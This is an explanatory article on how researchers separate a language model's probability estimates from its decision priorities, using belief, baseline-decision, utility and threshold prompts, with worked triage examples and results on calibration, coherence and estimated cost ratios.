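# Separating a language model's beliefs from its decisions: belief, baseline-decision, utility and threshold prompts

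## How probabilities and costs determine a decision

People now ask language models (AI systems that reply to text with text) questions that require a decision as well as facts, such as whether a patient should go to hospital or whether a bank should block a payment. The facts in such cases are uncertain, so either answer can turn out to be a mistake. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, separates how likely the relevant event is (its probability) from how good or bad each outcome would be (its utility). In 2026, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University used this separation to study language models. They ask a model for a probability without mentioning a decision, separately ask it for decisions with and without stated priorities, and then check how consistent the answers are.

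In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. One of their invented patients is a 58-year-old man who passed red urine once this morning, without pain. His urine is now clear and he feels fine. He is an ex-smoker who smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for twenty years (20 pack-years).

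Suppose a model tells this man not to go to the emergency department. It may have put the chance of an emergency at one in fifty, or it may have put it at one in five and treated a needless visit as nearly as bad as a missed emergency. The advice is the same in both cases, but a model that cannot recognise emergencies needs better diagnostic ability, as Yamin and colleagues point out, while a model with the wrong priorities needs someone to state the right ones. Similarly, two doctors can agree on the probability and still give opposite advice because they weigh the errors differently.

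### From expected cost to a threshold

The *state* is what the decision-maker does not know, here whether the man needs emergency care now. The *action* is what the decision-maker controls, here whether to refer him to the emergency department. Referring him when he does not need emergency care is a false positive, and failing to refer him when he does is a false negative. The costs of these errors are cFP and cFN, and p is the probability that he needs emergency care.

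The *expected cost* of an action is the average of the costs it could bring, with each cost weighted by its probability. Referral is a mistake only if there is no emergency, which has probability 1 − p. Holding back is a mistake only if there is one. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the resulting formulas for any choice between acting and holding back. For this patient they are:

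- expected cost of referring = (1 − p) × cFP
- expected cost of not referring = p × cFN

As p rises, referring gets cheaper and not referring gets dearer, so the two costs meet at a single probability. To find it, set them equal:

(1 − p) × cFP = p × cFN

Adding p × cFP to both sides gives cFP = p × (cFP + cFN), and dividing by the bracket gives the decision threshold:

p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, since doubling both leaves p* where it was. With the cost ratio r defined as cFN divided by cFP, the threshold becomes

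p* = 1 / (1 + r)

Referral has the lower expected cost when the probability is above p*, and holding back does when it is below. At p* the two expected costs are equal, and the usual convention is to refer.

Now suppose the man's probability of an emergency is 0.20, and take one needless referral as the unit of cost.

| Cost ratio r | Threshold 1/(1+r) | Expected cost of referring | Expected cost of not referring | Cheaper action |
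|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | do not refer |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.40 | do not refer |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 1.00 | refer |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 2.00 | refer |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 3.80 | refer |

A model can assign the same probability to an emergency and correctly refer him at r = 5 but keep him at home at r = 1. The decision switches at r = 4, where both actions have an expected cost of 0.80. The ratio can also be below 1. At r = 0.1, the threshold is 0.91, so the visit would be justified only if an emergency were nearly certain.

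cFP and cFN each measure how much worse the wrong action is than the right one in the same state, which may differ from the total cost of the wrong action. For example, say a visit costs 1, whether or not there is an emergency, and an untreated emergency costs 11. If there is an emergency, staying at home costs 10 more than going, so cFN is 10. If there is none, going costs 1 more than staying at home, so cFP is 1. The cost ratio is therefore 10, although an untreated emergency costs 11 times as much as a visit. When a problem gives rewards instead of costs, the difference in each state is the best available payoff minus the payoff of the other action.

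The threshold can also be expressed as betting odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and at the threshold they equal 1/r, or "1 to r". Referral is in effect a bet that risks one needless visit to avoid a loss r times as large, and it breaks even at those odds. Researchers who evaluate medical tests use this conversion routinely. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. For this reason Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, propose that charts with the threshold on the horizontal axis label that axis "preference".

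Small differences between low thresholds reflect large differences in preference. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a 2026 paper, treats thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30 as the reasonable range for sending a sample to an expert. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 reduces the weight of a missed malignancy relative to an unnecessary escalation about eightfold, from about 19 times to about 2.33 times.

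### One decision fits many explanations

We can infer much less from the formula when we know only the decision. If a model declines to refer the man, its probability was below 1/(1 + r), but many combinations of probability and cost ratio satisfy that condition. A probability of 0.02 would lead to this decision at any cost ratio below 49, and a probability of 0.20 at any ratio below 4. Even a probability of 0.60 would do so if the model considered a missed emergency less than two-thirds as bad as a needless visit. Economists call this an identification problem because the observations fit more than one explanation.

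An analyst cannot separate a model's probabilities from its cost ratio just by collecting more decisions. The rule "refer when p is at least 1/(1 + r)" is the same as "refer when r times the odds is at least 1", so the decision depends only on the product of the cost ratio and the odds. A second model that doubled the odds of an emergency for every patient and halved the cost ratio would make all the same decisions. To tell the two models apart, the analyst also needs the probabilities. If the man's probability is known to be 0.20, "do not refer" means that r was below 4. Decisions about many patients with different probabilities can narrow the range of possible values enough to estimate r.

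*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) makes the same point about people. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers another player a share of a sum of money, and if that player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists took as evidence of a preference for fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (one selfish, one that values both players' payoffs) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, but two of those four are selfish and do so only because they expect smaller offers to be refused too often.

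Economists usually handled this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct and attributing the rest of their behaviour to preferences. Manski thought this assumption was often wildly implausible, because people have to form their expectations from the same limited data that economists struggle to learn from. He argued for asking people for their probabilities instead. The equivalent shortcut with a language model would be to assume that its belief matches the true frequency of emergencies and attribute each missed case to its priorities. A model that had only misjudged the symptoms would then seem indifferent to missed emergencies.

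### Where the theory comes from

Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) credits the modern theory of utility to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theory measures utility through preferences among gambles. If a person ranks three outcomes, there is exactly one probability at which they find a gamble between the best and the worst as attractive as the middle outcome for certain. That probability sets the middle outcome's position on a numerical scale. If the person's preferences meet a few conditions, they always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility. Minimising expected cost is the same rule, with cost treated as negative utility.

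Savage also measured belief through choices. In his example, a man holds two eggs, one brown and one white, and an experimenter offers him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, he considers it more likely than the white one to be good. This inference holds only if he would name the same egg for a different prize, which Savage made a postulate of his theory.

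Both methods hold one factor fixed to measure the other. The gambles have known probabilities, so the choice between them reveals utility. The man's choice of egg reveals his belief because the dollar is the same whichever egg he names. An ordinary medical question to a chatbot fixes neither factor, so the answer alone doesn't separate the model's belief from its utility.

Savage was wary of asking people directly how probable they think something is. He questioned whether their answers would relate to anything they do besides answering questions. The objection applies to Manski's surveys, and at least as strongly to language models, whose behaviour often consists of replies. Researchers can address it by checking whether the stated probabilities account for the decisions. Savage did accept the compromise of asking people what they would do in a described situation, such as a triage question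 about an invented patient.

Pauker and Kassirer applied the same reasoning to medical treatment in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor can treat, withhold treatment or order a test, so there are two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat at once. Between them the doctor should test and act on the result. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Savage's introductory example offers the same three kinds of option. A cook with five good eggs in a bowl can break a doubtful sixth into the bowl, throw it away, or check it by breaking it into a saucer, which then has to be washed. The question about the man with red urine offers no test, so it has a single threshold.

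### Calibration and ranking

The threshold rule takes a probability as its input, and a model's probabilities can be well calibrated but rank patients poorly, or the reverse. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and what actually happens. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, gives the example of a model that predicts a 10% risk of death, which is well calibrated if about 10% of the patients given that prediction die. Ranking ability is how reliably patients who have the condition get higher numbers than patients who do not, regardless of the exact values. The standard measure of it is the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines as the probability that a randomly drawn patient with the disease scores above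 a randomly drawn healthy one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

Two sets of probabilities can have the same AUROC but lead to different decisions. For example, a model might give probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 to two patients with emergencies, and 0.20 and 0.05 to two without. It ranks the emergency higher in three of the four possible pairs of an emergency and a non-emergency, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four probabilities doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. But at a cost ratio of 5, with a threshold of 0.17, two patients go to hospital under the original probabilities and none under the halved ones.

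The ROC curve plots the share of emergencies that the rule refers (vertical axis) against the share of non-emergencies that it refers (horizontal axis) as the threshold changes. With the original numbers and a threshold of 0.17, the rule refers one of the two emergencies and one of the two non-emergencies. At 0.09 it refers both emergencies and still only one non-emergency, and at 0.05 it refers everyone. Each cost ratio sets a threshold and so corresponds to a point on the curve. The AUROC summarises the whole curve, so it doesn't determine which threshold to use.

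Language models can also rank cases well while giving poorly calibrated probabilities. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested on triage had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99 on the main set of cases, yet most were poorly calibrated. Such a model orders patients almost perfectly but may still refer far too many or too few of them when its probabilities are compared with the correct threshold. Calibration also differs from *coherence*, the fit between a model's decisions and its own probabilities. Suppose the true chance of an emergency is 0.20, a model puts it at 0.05, and the cost ratio is 10. Keeping the patient at home is then coherent with the model's probability, but it is the wrong decision because the true chance is above the threshold for referral.

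### The four prompts

The procedure sends the model the same description of the patient four times, each with a different question. The probability question goes in a separate context from the decision questions, so that the model cannot adjust either answer to match the other. The table shows the prompts from the triage study for the man with red urine. Where a prompt states priorities, it uses a cost ratio of 10.

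| Prompt | What it states, besides the patient's details | What it asks | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief prompt | Nothing: no costs and no decision to make | The probability, from 0 to 1, that he needs emergency care now | The model's estimate of how likely an emergency is |
| Baseline-decision prompt | Nothing about how to weigh the errors | Whether he should go to the emergency department now, yes or no | The model's default trade-off, once an analyst compares the decision with the elicited probability |
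| Utility prompt | A missed emergency costs 10 and an unnecessary visit costs 1; choose the lower expected cost | The same yes-or-no question | Whether the model can turn stated costs into a decision |
| Threshold prompt | Answer yes if the probability of needing emergency care is at least 0.09, and no if it is below | The same yes-or-no question | Whether the model can apply a cut-off that someone else has worked out |

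The utility and threshold prompts describe the same priorities, because 1/(1 + 10) is about 0.09. With the utility prompt, the model has to judge the probability, derive the threshold (or compare the two expected costs directly) and then choose. The threshold prompt provides the threshold, so the model only has to judge the probability and choose.

If the model answers the belief prompt with 0.05, then "no" to all three decision prompts is coherent, and the only remaining question is whether 0.05 is a good estimate. If it instead answers 0.20 and still says "no" to the baseline-decision prompt, it has behaved as if a missed emergency were less than four times as bad as a needless visit. Under the stated ratio of 10, it should switch to "yes" on the utility and threshold prompts, because 0.20 is well above the threshold of 0.09. If it switches for the threshold prompt but not for the utility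 prompt, it probably failed to derive the threshold from the ratio. If it switches for neither, it may have failed to apply the instruction, or it may have applied it to a lower probability than the one it reported when no decision was at stake.

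## Asking for a probability without a decision

If a model refers the man with red urine, an elicited probability of 0.20 implies a cost ratio of at least 4, and one of 0.05 implies a ratio of at least 19. A belief prompt whose wording shifts the probability will therefore mislead an analyst about the model's priorities.

### The wording of a belief prompt

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) presents a prompt template and tests it on four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and colic in children. The prompt describes a patient and asks for the probability that the patient has a named condition. The model must reply with two lines, one for "No" and one for "Yes", each with a number between 0 and 1, and no other text. The prompt includes an example of this layout with 0.50 on both lines.

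The decision prompt uses the same patient description as the belief prompt. A program writes this description from a medical record. For example, one patient is a man aged 50 to 69, in hospital, with an abnormality on his heart trace. If the decision prompt added or left out a symptom, a change in the model's answer might come from the symptom rather than from the model's priorities.

The template also needs a precise event. The heart question specifies "moderate or greater" disease, and the fever question gives the temperatures that count as a fever. Without such limits, a model might include mild disease when it estimates the probability and ignore it when it decides. The event must also be the one that determines the consequences of each choice. For the man with red urine, that is whether he needs emergency care now, not whether he has bladder cancer. His chance of having cancer could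 be fairly high even if an appointment next week would be soon enough.

The reply must be numerical because a word such as "unlikely" could mean 0.05 or 0.30, so an analyst cannot compare it with a threshold of 0.09. Asking for the probabilities of both "No" and "Yes" lets the analyst check that they add up to 1. The 0.50 in the example favours neither answer, although it could still pull an unsure model's reply towards 0.50.

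A drawback of banning extra text is that the same prompt can elicit a worked-out estimate from a model that can reason before it answers and a quick guess from one that can't. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, measured the effect of reasoning, which models do by writing out intermediate steps. They invented classes of protein, told models how likely each class was and how each would behave in experiments, and asked for updated probabilities after each result. The models' answers soon diverged from the exact solution when they didn't reason, but recent models came very close to it when they did.

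### Repeated samples

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different probabilities. Yamin and colleagues gave each model 200 cases from each diagnosis task, repeating each case five times. The standard deviation of the repeated answers averaged between 0.09 and 0.11, depending on the model. It ranged from 0.04 for Llama 4 Scout on diabetes to 0.17 for GPT-5 (at its minimal reasoning setting) on colic.

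A spread of 0.10 is large compared with a decision threshold of 0.09. Averaging reduces the spread. If the answers vary independently, the mean of five has a standard deviation of 0.10/√5, or about 0.045. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues use a five-answer mean as the reference belief. They then give the model the same evidence in a fresh context and ask for both a decision and, again, its probability.

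The second number will differ from the reference even if the decision has no effect on the model's estimate. To allow for this, they calculate the average difference that chance alone would produce:

√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_A is the standard deviation of single answers to the belief prompt, and σ_C is the standard deviation of the probabilities stated with a decision. The division by 5 accounts for the averaging, and √(2/π), about 0.80, converts a standard deviation into an average absolute difference for a normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 0.10, the result is about 0.09, so an observed difference of 0.09 would not be evidence that the decision had changed the model's estimate.

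Averaging repeated answers matters less for conclusions about a whole set of patients. Yamin, Tang and colleagues estimated implied cost ratios from the same four diagnosis tasks in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026). Using the mean of five answers instead of a single probability changed the typical ratio by less than 2%. Random errors for different patients partly cancel in such an estimate, but not when someone judges a single decision about one patient.

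### Why the decision goes in a separate conversation

Economists who study people have two reasons to worry about asking for beliefs and decisions together. The first is that stating a belief can change what a person does next. For example, a player who has to estimate the chance that a partner will cheat may think about cheating for the first time, and then cheat. Yamin and colleagues cite Croson's *Thinking like a game theorist* (2000) and Blanco and colleagues' *Belief elicitation in experiments* (2010) for this concern.

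The other worry is hedging, which Blanco and colleagues study. Say a player earns $10 if she and her partner both cooperate, and nothing if she cooperates and her partner cheats. She thinks her partner is 80% likely to cooperate, so she cooperates. If the experimenter also pays her for an accurate forecast, she can insure herself by reporting 50%. That forecast earns less on average but more when her partner cheats and the game pays her nothing. The experimenter then underestimates how much she trusts her partner.

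The first problem is more direct in language models, because each answer is generated from everything earlier in the conversation, including any probability the model has just written. In the May study, Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of a visible number by copying each model's own probability from a separate conversation into the decision prompt. The models became more likely to commit to a diagnosis instead of deferring. With GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, the share of decisions that matched the best-fitting costs rose from 74.6% to 100%. If the researchers had asked for both answers in one conversation, they might have concluded that the model was almost perfectly coherent.

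The order of questions also matters. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared two language models with people on a scenario about the gender of doctors and nurses, and found that question order substantially affected the probabilities, particularly those the models gave.

Filbry and colleagues measured how much more consistent a model looks when it can see its earlier answers. They took questions about future events, such as whether a film would score 95% or more on a review site, and asked for the probabilities of several related events. They then checked three rules:

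- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- The probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes should add up to 1.
- An event should be at least as probable as any narrower event that it includes.

When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could evidently apply the rules when the conversation included the other numbers. Some of the violations across conversations may be due to chance, but the size of the drop suggests that a single-conversation test mostly measures whether a model can keep its text consistent.

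Asking each question in a new conversation is an easy way to remove this influence. A person would still remember the first question when answering the second, but a model receives only the new prompt, unless the system carries memory between conversations.

### Scoring rules and unknown preferences

Experimenters often pay people according to a *proper scoring rule*, which makes the honest probability the best one to report. The squared-error rule (also called the Brier score) is the standard example. If q is the reported probability, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it doesn't. A person whose real belief is p therefore expects a penalty of

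p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p. With a belief of 0.20, the expected penalty is 0.16 for reporting 0.20, 0.17 for reporting 0.10 and 0.25 for reporting 0.50.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the distance between the report q and the outcome, the expected penalty at a belief of 0.20 is 0.20 + 0.60q. The best report is then 0, as it is for any belief below one half.

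A scoring rule encourages honest reporting only if the respondent wants a good score. Experimenters can pay people according to their scores and assume they prefer more money, but they must still consider attitudes to risk, since a risk-averse person may report a number closer to one half to avoid a very bad score. Yamin and colleagues consider any such assumption about preferences hard to justify for a language model, and they point out that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. A prompt can include a penalty, but usually nothing happens to the model afterwards. If training has favoured cautious-sounding answers, the model may report a higher risk than the one that guides its decisions.

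An experimenter would need to know the model's preferences to design a rule that elicits its beliefs, but the purpose of eliciting its beliefs is to work out its preferences. Yamin and colleagues therefore use a scoring rule only to test whether the model's answers are stable. In a version of the belief prompt, they tell the model that its score will be determined by squared error, and they compare its answers with those to the standard prompt. A model that reports a settled belief should give the same answer to both prompts, just as the man in Savage's example of the two eggs should name the same egg whatever the prize.

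The announcement made no clear difference for three of the four models. The typical gap between the two prompts (the root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight) was 0.11 for GPT-5 Minimal, 0.07 for GPT-5 High and 0.09 for DeepSeek-R1. Chance could account for gaps of this size, because two independent answers to an identical prompt would differ by about 1.4 times the standard deviation of one answer, or roughly 0.13 to 0.16 for these models. Llama's gap was 0.22, well above the 0.14 that chance would produce. On diabetes, Llama's answers to the same prompt varied by only 0.04, but the announcement moved them by 0.25.

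### Adding costs to the belief prompt

In the May study, Yamin and colleagues tried an alternative belief prompt that lists the penalties for a missed condition, a false alarm and a deferred diagnosis before asking for the probability. The model will have to decide under these penalties, but they don't change the evidence, so the probability should stay the same.

To compare the two prompts, they measured sufficiency, which holds when a model's decisions carry no information about the true outcome beyond its reported probability. They trained a statistical model to predict each decision from the reported probability, then added the patient's true condition as a second input. If the second input improves the predictions, the language model's decisions reflect something about the patient that its probability left out. The last column below shows how much larger this improvement was, in percentage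 points, when the belief prompt included the costs. A positive number means that including the costs made the probabilities a worse summary of what guided the decisions.

| Model | Spread on repetition | Gap after announcing squared error | Shift after stating costs | Change in sufficiency measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | +8.1 |
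| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 | +11.3 |

The decisions in this comparison came from prompts that stated the costs. For three of the four models, probabilities elicited with the same costs stated explained those decisions less well than probabilities from the plain prompt, the opposite of what one would expect. GPT-5 High is the most surprising case, because its sufficiency measure worsened by 8.1 points even though its probabilities moved by only 0.11, little more than on repetition. The fourth model, Llama, improved slightly. The results for monotonicity, the requirement that higher probabilities go with more diagnoses, were mixed.

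One possible explanation is that the costs influence the probabilities the models report. Suppose the evidence supports 0.08 and the cost ratio is 10, so that the threshold is 0.09. Because missing an emergency is costly, a model might report 0.15 and refer the patient. The referral would look coherent, although the evidence alone supports not referring. The costs would have counted twice, once in the probability and again in the threshold. In later work on training, Yamin and colleagues found that small models also change their probabilities when payoffs appear.

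However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the costs, because the two prompts differ in other ways. The version with costs also requires the probabilities to add up to 1, and its example shows 0.30 for "No" and 0.70 for "Yes" instead of 0.50 for both. An example with a high number for "Yes" could raise the answers by itself. A cleaner comparison would change only the lines about costs.

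The choice of prompt had a limited effect on most models' estimated priorities. The implied cost ratio typically differed between prompts by 0.12 to 0.20 for the two GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek-R1, but by 0.59 for Llama. Yamin and colleagues used the plain prompt for their main results because it had better sufficiency.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

A model's answers to different belief prompts should also be consistent with each other. The *law of iterated expectation* gives one way to check. A probability that ignores some unknown detail must equal the average of the probabilities for each possible value of that detail, weighted by how likely each value is. For an event E, evidence x and a detail z with several possible values,

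P(E given x) = sum over all values of z of P(z given x) × P(E given x and z)

Suppose a model gives a 0.20 probability that the man has an emergency when the prompt doesn't mention whether he takes blood thinners. In separate conversations, it gives a 0.30 probability that he takes them, a 0.16 probability of an emergency if he does, and a 0.10 probability if he doesn't. Together, these three answers imply a probability of 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.118, so the direct answer is 0.082 too high to be consistent with them. Changing the 0.30 wouldn't remove the inconsistency, because a weighted average of 0.16 and 0.10 can't exceed 0.16.

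Yamin and colleagues ran this test on their diagnosis tasks, leaving out one of the patient's attributes and then asking about it. They divided each discrepancy by the direct probability, which gives 0.082/0.20, or 41%, in the example. For comparison, they trained conventional statistical models to predict the true probabilities with and without the missing attribute. The four language models were typically much less consistent than the statistical models, and none of the four was best throughout. Language models that did well on the tests comparing probabilities with decisions did not always do well on this one.

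The two kinds of test can disagree because each decision depends only on the probability for the case at hand. At a cost ratio of 5, the threshold is 0.17. The model in the example refers the man when it isn't told whether he takes blood thinners, because 0.20 is above the threshold. It would keep him at home if told that he takes them, and also if told that he doesn't. Each decision follows correctly from the probability reported for that case, but together they make no sense, since the model would reverse its advice whichever answer it was given. An analyst can therefore use such probabilities to explain the model's decisions, but a hospital would have good reason not to rely on them.

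Newer models do better on a version of the test with more controlled evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven frontier models short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of a news source, and asked about a claim in separate calls. One hidden detail was whether the source was careful or careless. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the weighted averages of their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. The other models had larger discrepancies, especially when the records used words such as "usually" instead of numbers and the claim depended on several linked facts. Clinical descriptions resemble these harder cases, so the discrepancies may be larger in medicine.

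Potash also separated random inconsistency from persistent inconsistency by modeling each discrepancy as μ + e, where μ is fixed for a given question and e varies with the wording. Asking each question in three wordings gives an estimate of e's variance. The average of the three discrepancies still contains a third of that variance, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of the persistent part. Measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the betting odds), GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy of 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency, but Gemini's probabilities would still conflict.

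This makes the test useful even when nobody knows the right answer. In all seven models, larger discrepancies were associated with less accurate probabilities. Part of this association is unavoidable, since two conflicting estimates cannot both be right. But we can't tell from the discrepancy which estimate to trust. On the questions where Gemini was most inconsistent, the weighted average was usually closer to the truth, whereas for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer had the smaller error on average.

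Other researchers have tested how models revise their probabilities when new evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem gives the correct revision, based on the earlier probability and on how likely the evidence would be if the event were real and if it were not. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models followed the theorem more closely, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. With some, the model made almost exactly the revision that the theorem requires given its own probabilities, while with others it seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

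The rules of thumb often gave better results on the final task than exact calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are wrong. If a model misjudges how often a symptom occurs in emergencies, correct arithmetic will carry the mistake into the final probability, but a less consistent shortcut may happen to avoid it. A researcher might reasonably prefer the shortcut for the most accurate forecast, but needs the probability the model used, even if it is inaccurate, to explain a decision.

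## Asking for a decision without stated priorities

With the baseline-decision prompt, the model has to decide whether the man with red urine should go to the emergency department now, without being given any priorities. It can't be certain of avoiding both a missed emergency and a needless visit, so its answer depends on how it weighs one against the other by default.

In their work on training, Yamin and colleagues argue that no action is justified until someone states the costs. When the answer format let small language models flag missing costs, they identified which ones were missing, if any, with only 11% to 43% accuracy. People who ask a chatbot about a symptom don't usually state costs, so the model's default trade-off often determines the advice they get. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues found that this default varied between models, and even between reasoning settings of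 the same model.

### Bounds from single decisions

Suppose the man's elicited probability is 0.30 and the model doesn't refer him. His probability must be below the model's threshold, so 0.30 < 1/(1 + r), and r is below 2.33. Now suppose the model refers a second patient, whose elicited probability is 0.40. Then 0.40 ≥ 1/(1 + r), so r is at least 1.5. If the same cost ratio applies to both decisions, it is between 1.5 and 2.33.

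Each patient has a break-even ratio of (1 − p)/p, the odds against an emergency. If the model refers the patient, its cost ratio is at or above this number. Otherwise, it is below. The table adds three more invented patients.

| Elicited probability | Break-even ratio | Decision | Range of r so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.33 | do not refer | below 2.33 |
| 0.40 | 1.50 | refer | 1.50 to 2.33 |
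| 0.10 | 9.00 | do not refer | 1.50 to 2.33 |
| 0.36 | 1.78 | refer | 1.78 to 2.33 |
| 0.33 | 2.03 | do not refer | 1.78 to 2.03 |

The patient at 0.10 doesn't narrow the range for r, because a model with any ratio in the existing range would keep that patient at home. Only patients near the threshold narrow it. A test set of obvious emergencies at 0.95 and trivial complaints at 0.01 would leave r anywhere between 0.05 and 99, even if the model handled every case sensibly. The calculation doesn't use the patients' true conditions, so an analyst can include cases that no doctor has diagnosed.

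If the model then refers a sixth patient at 0.25, r must be at least 3, and no single ratio fits all six decisions. Real data contain many such conflicts because the elicited probabilities vary by about 0.10 when the question is repeated, the decisions can vary too, and a decision may reflect something about the patient that the probability left out. The analyst therefore needs a method that tolerates exceptions.

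### Estimating the ratio from many decisions

Economists handle inconsistent choices with *random utility models*, which add a random element to the value of each option. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, the May 2026 study, Yamin and colleagues use the most common version, the logit model. If L(a) is the expected cost of action a, the probability of choosing it is

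Pr(a) = exp(−L(a)/s) / sum over all actions b of exp(−L(b)/s)

The number s sets the amount of randomness. When s is close to zero, the model almost always takes the cheapest action, and when s is very large, it chooses almost evenly among all of them. With only two actions, the log-odds of referral are

log [Pr(refer) / Pr(do not refer)] = [p × cFN − (1 − p) × cFP] / s

The right-hand side is zero when p equals the decision threshold, so the model is equally likely to refer and not to refer there. The right-hand side equals −cFP/s + p × (cFP + cFN)/s, which is linear in p, so a logistic regression of decisions on elicited probabilities estimates its intercept and slope. For example, an intercept of −3 and a slope of 9 give cFP/s = 3 and cFN/s = 9 − 3 = 6. The implied cost ratio is 2 and the threshold is 0.33.

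The regression estimates the costs by *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the values that make the observed decisions most probable. Under the line just described, which has a cost ratio of 2, the model has a 0.57 probability of not referring the patient at 0.30 and a 0.65 probability of referring the patient at 0.40. The product is 0.37. With the same slope, a ratio of 1 gives a product of 0.25 and a ratio of 8 gives 0.14, so a ratio of 2 fits best of the three. In practice, a program multiplies the probabilities of hundreds of decisions and adjusts the costs until the product stops rising.

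This method recovers only ratios of costs. Doubling cFP, cFN and s leaves every choice probability unchanged, so we cannot tell from the decisions whether a model has strong preferences and a lot of randomness or weak preferences and little randomness. Yamin and colleagues set s to 1 and report the costs relative to each other.

The logit rule resembles how a language model produces text. The model scores every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and draws one with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature), where the temperature is an adjustable setting. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that for a one-token answer this is exactly the logit rule, with the temperature in place of s. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios and estimated each model's risk aversion as a ratio of two coefficients,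 which cancelled out the temperature. All twelve were risk-averse, and the strongest aversion was almost four times the weakest.

The match is looser for a model that reasons before it answers, since its reasoning also varies between attempts. The match also doesn't guarantee that a model's scores follow expected cost. Buchanan and Foster found that scores depended partly on the order of the options. When both portfolios were identical, several models chose the same position almost every time. Buchanan and Foster removed this effect by asking each question twice, with the portfolios swapped, and averaging the results. The triage and diagnosis prompts always mention "yes" before "no", so a similar bias could affect decisions about patients near the threshold.

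The estimate also assumes one set of costs for all patients. In the February study, Yamin and colleagues don't let the costs depend on a patient's other details, because they could then explain any pattern of decisions perfectly by giving each patient costs that made the chosen action the best one. But a model with a good reason to vary its priorities will look inconsistent. For instance, a hospital visit might be a greater burden for a frail patient, and a model that allows for this has no single cost ratio.

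### Deferral as a third action

In the diagnosis tasks of the May study, a model can diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The prompt first asks whether the model can decide if the patient is likely to have the condition, then what it would decide if it had to. Yamin and colleagues count a "no" to the first question as a deferral.

Deferral has a cost of its own, cD, which is the same whether or not the patient has the condition. The expected costs are

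- diagnose: (1 − p) × cFP
- rule out: p × cFN
- defer: cD

Deferring has the lowest expected loss when p lies between cD/cFN and 1 − cD/cFP. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 0.4 for a deferral. The model should then rule out the condition below 0.08, diagnose it above 0.60 and defer in between. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for ordering a medical test have the same structure. If the loss for a deferral were above 0.83, deferring would never be the best action, and the single threshold of 0.17 would apply again.

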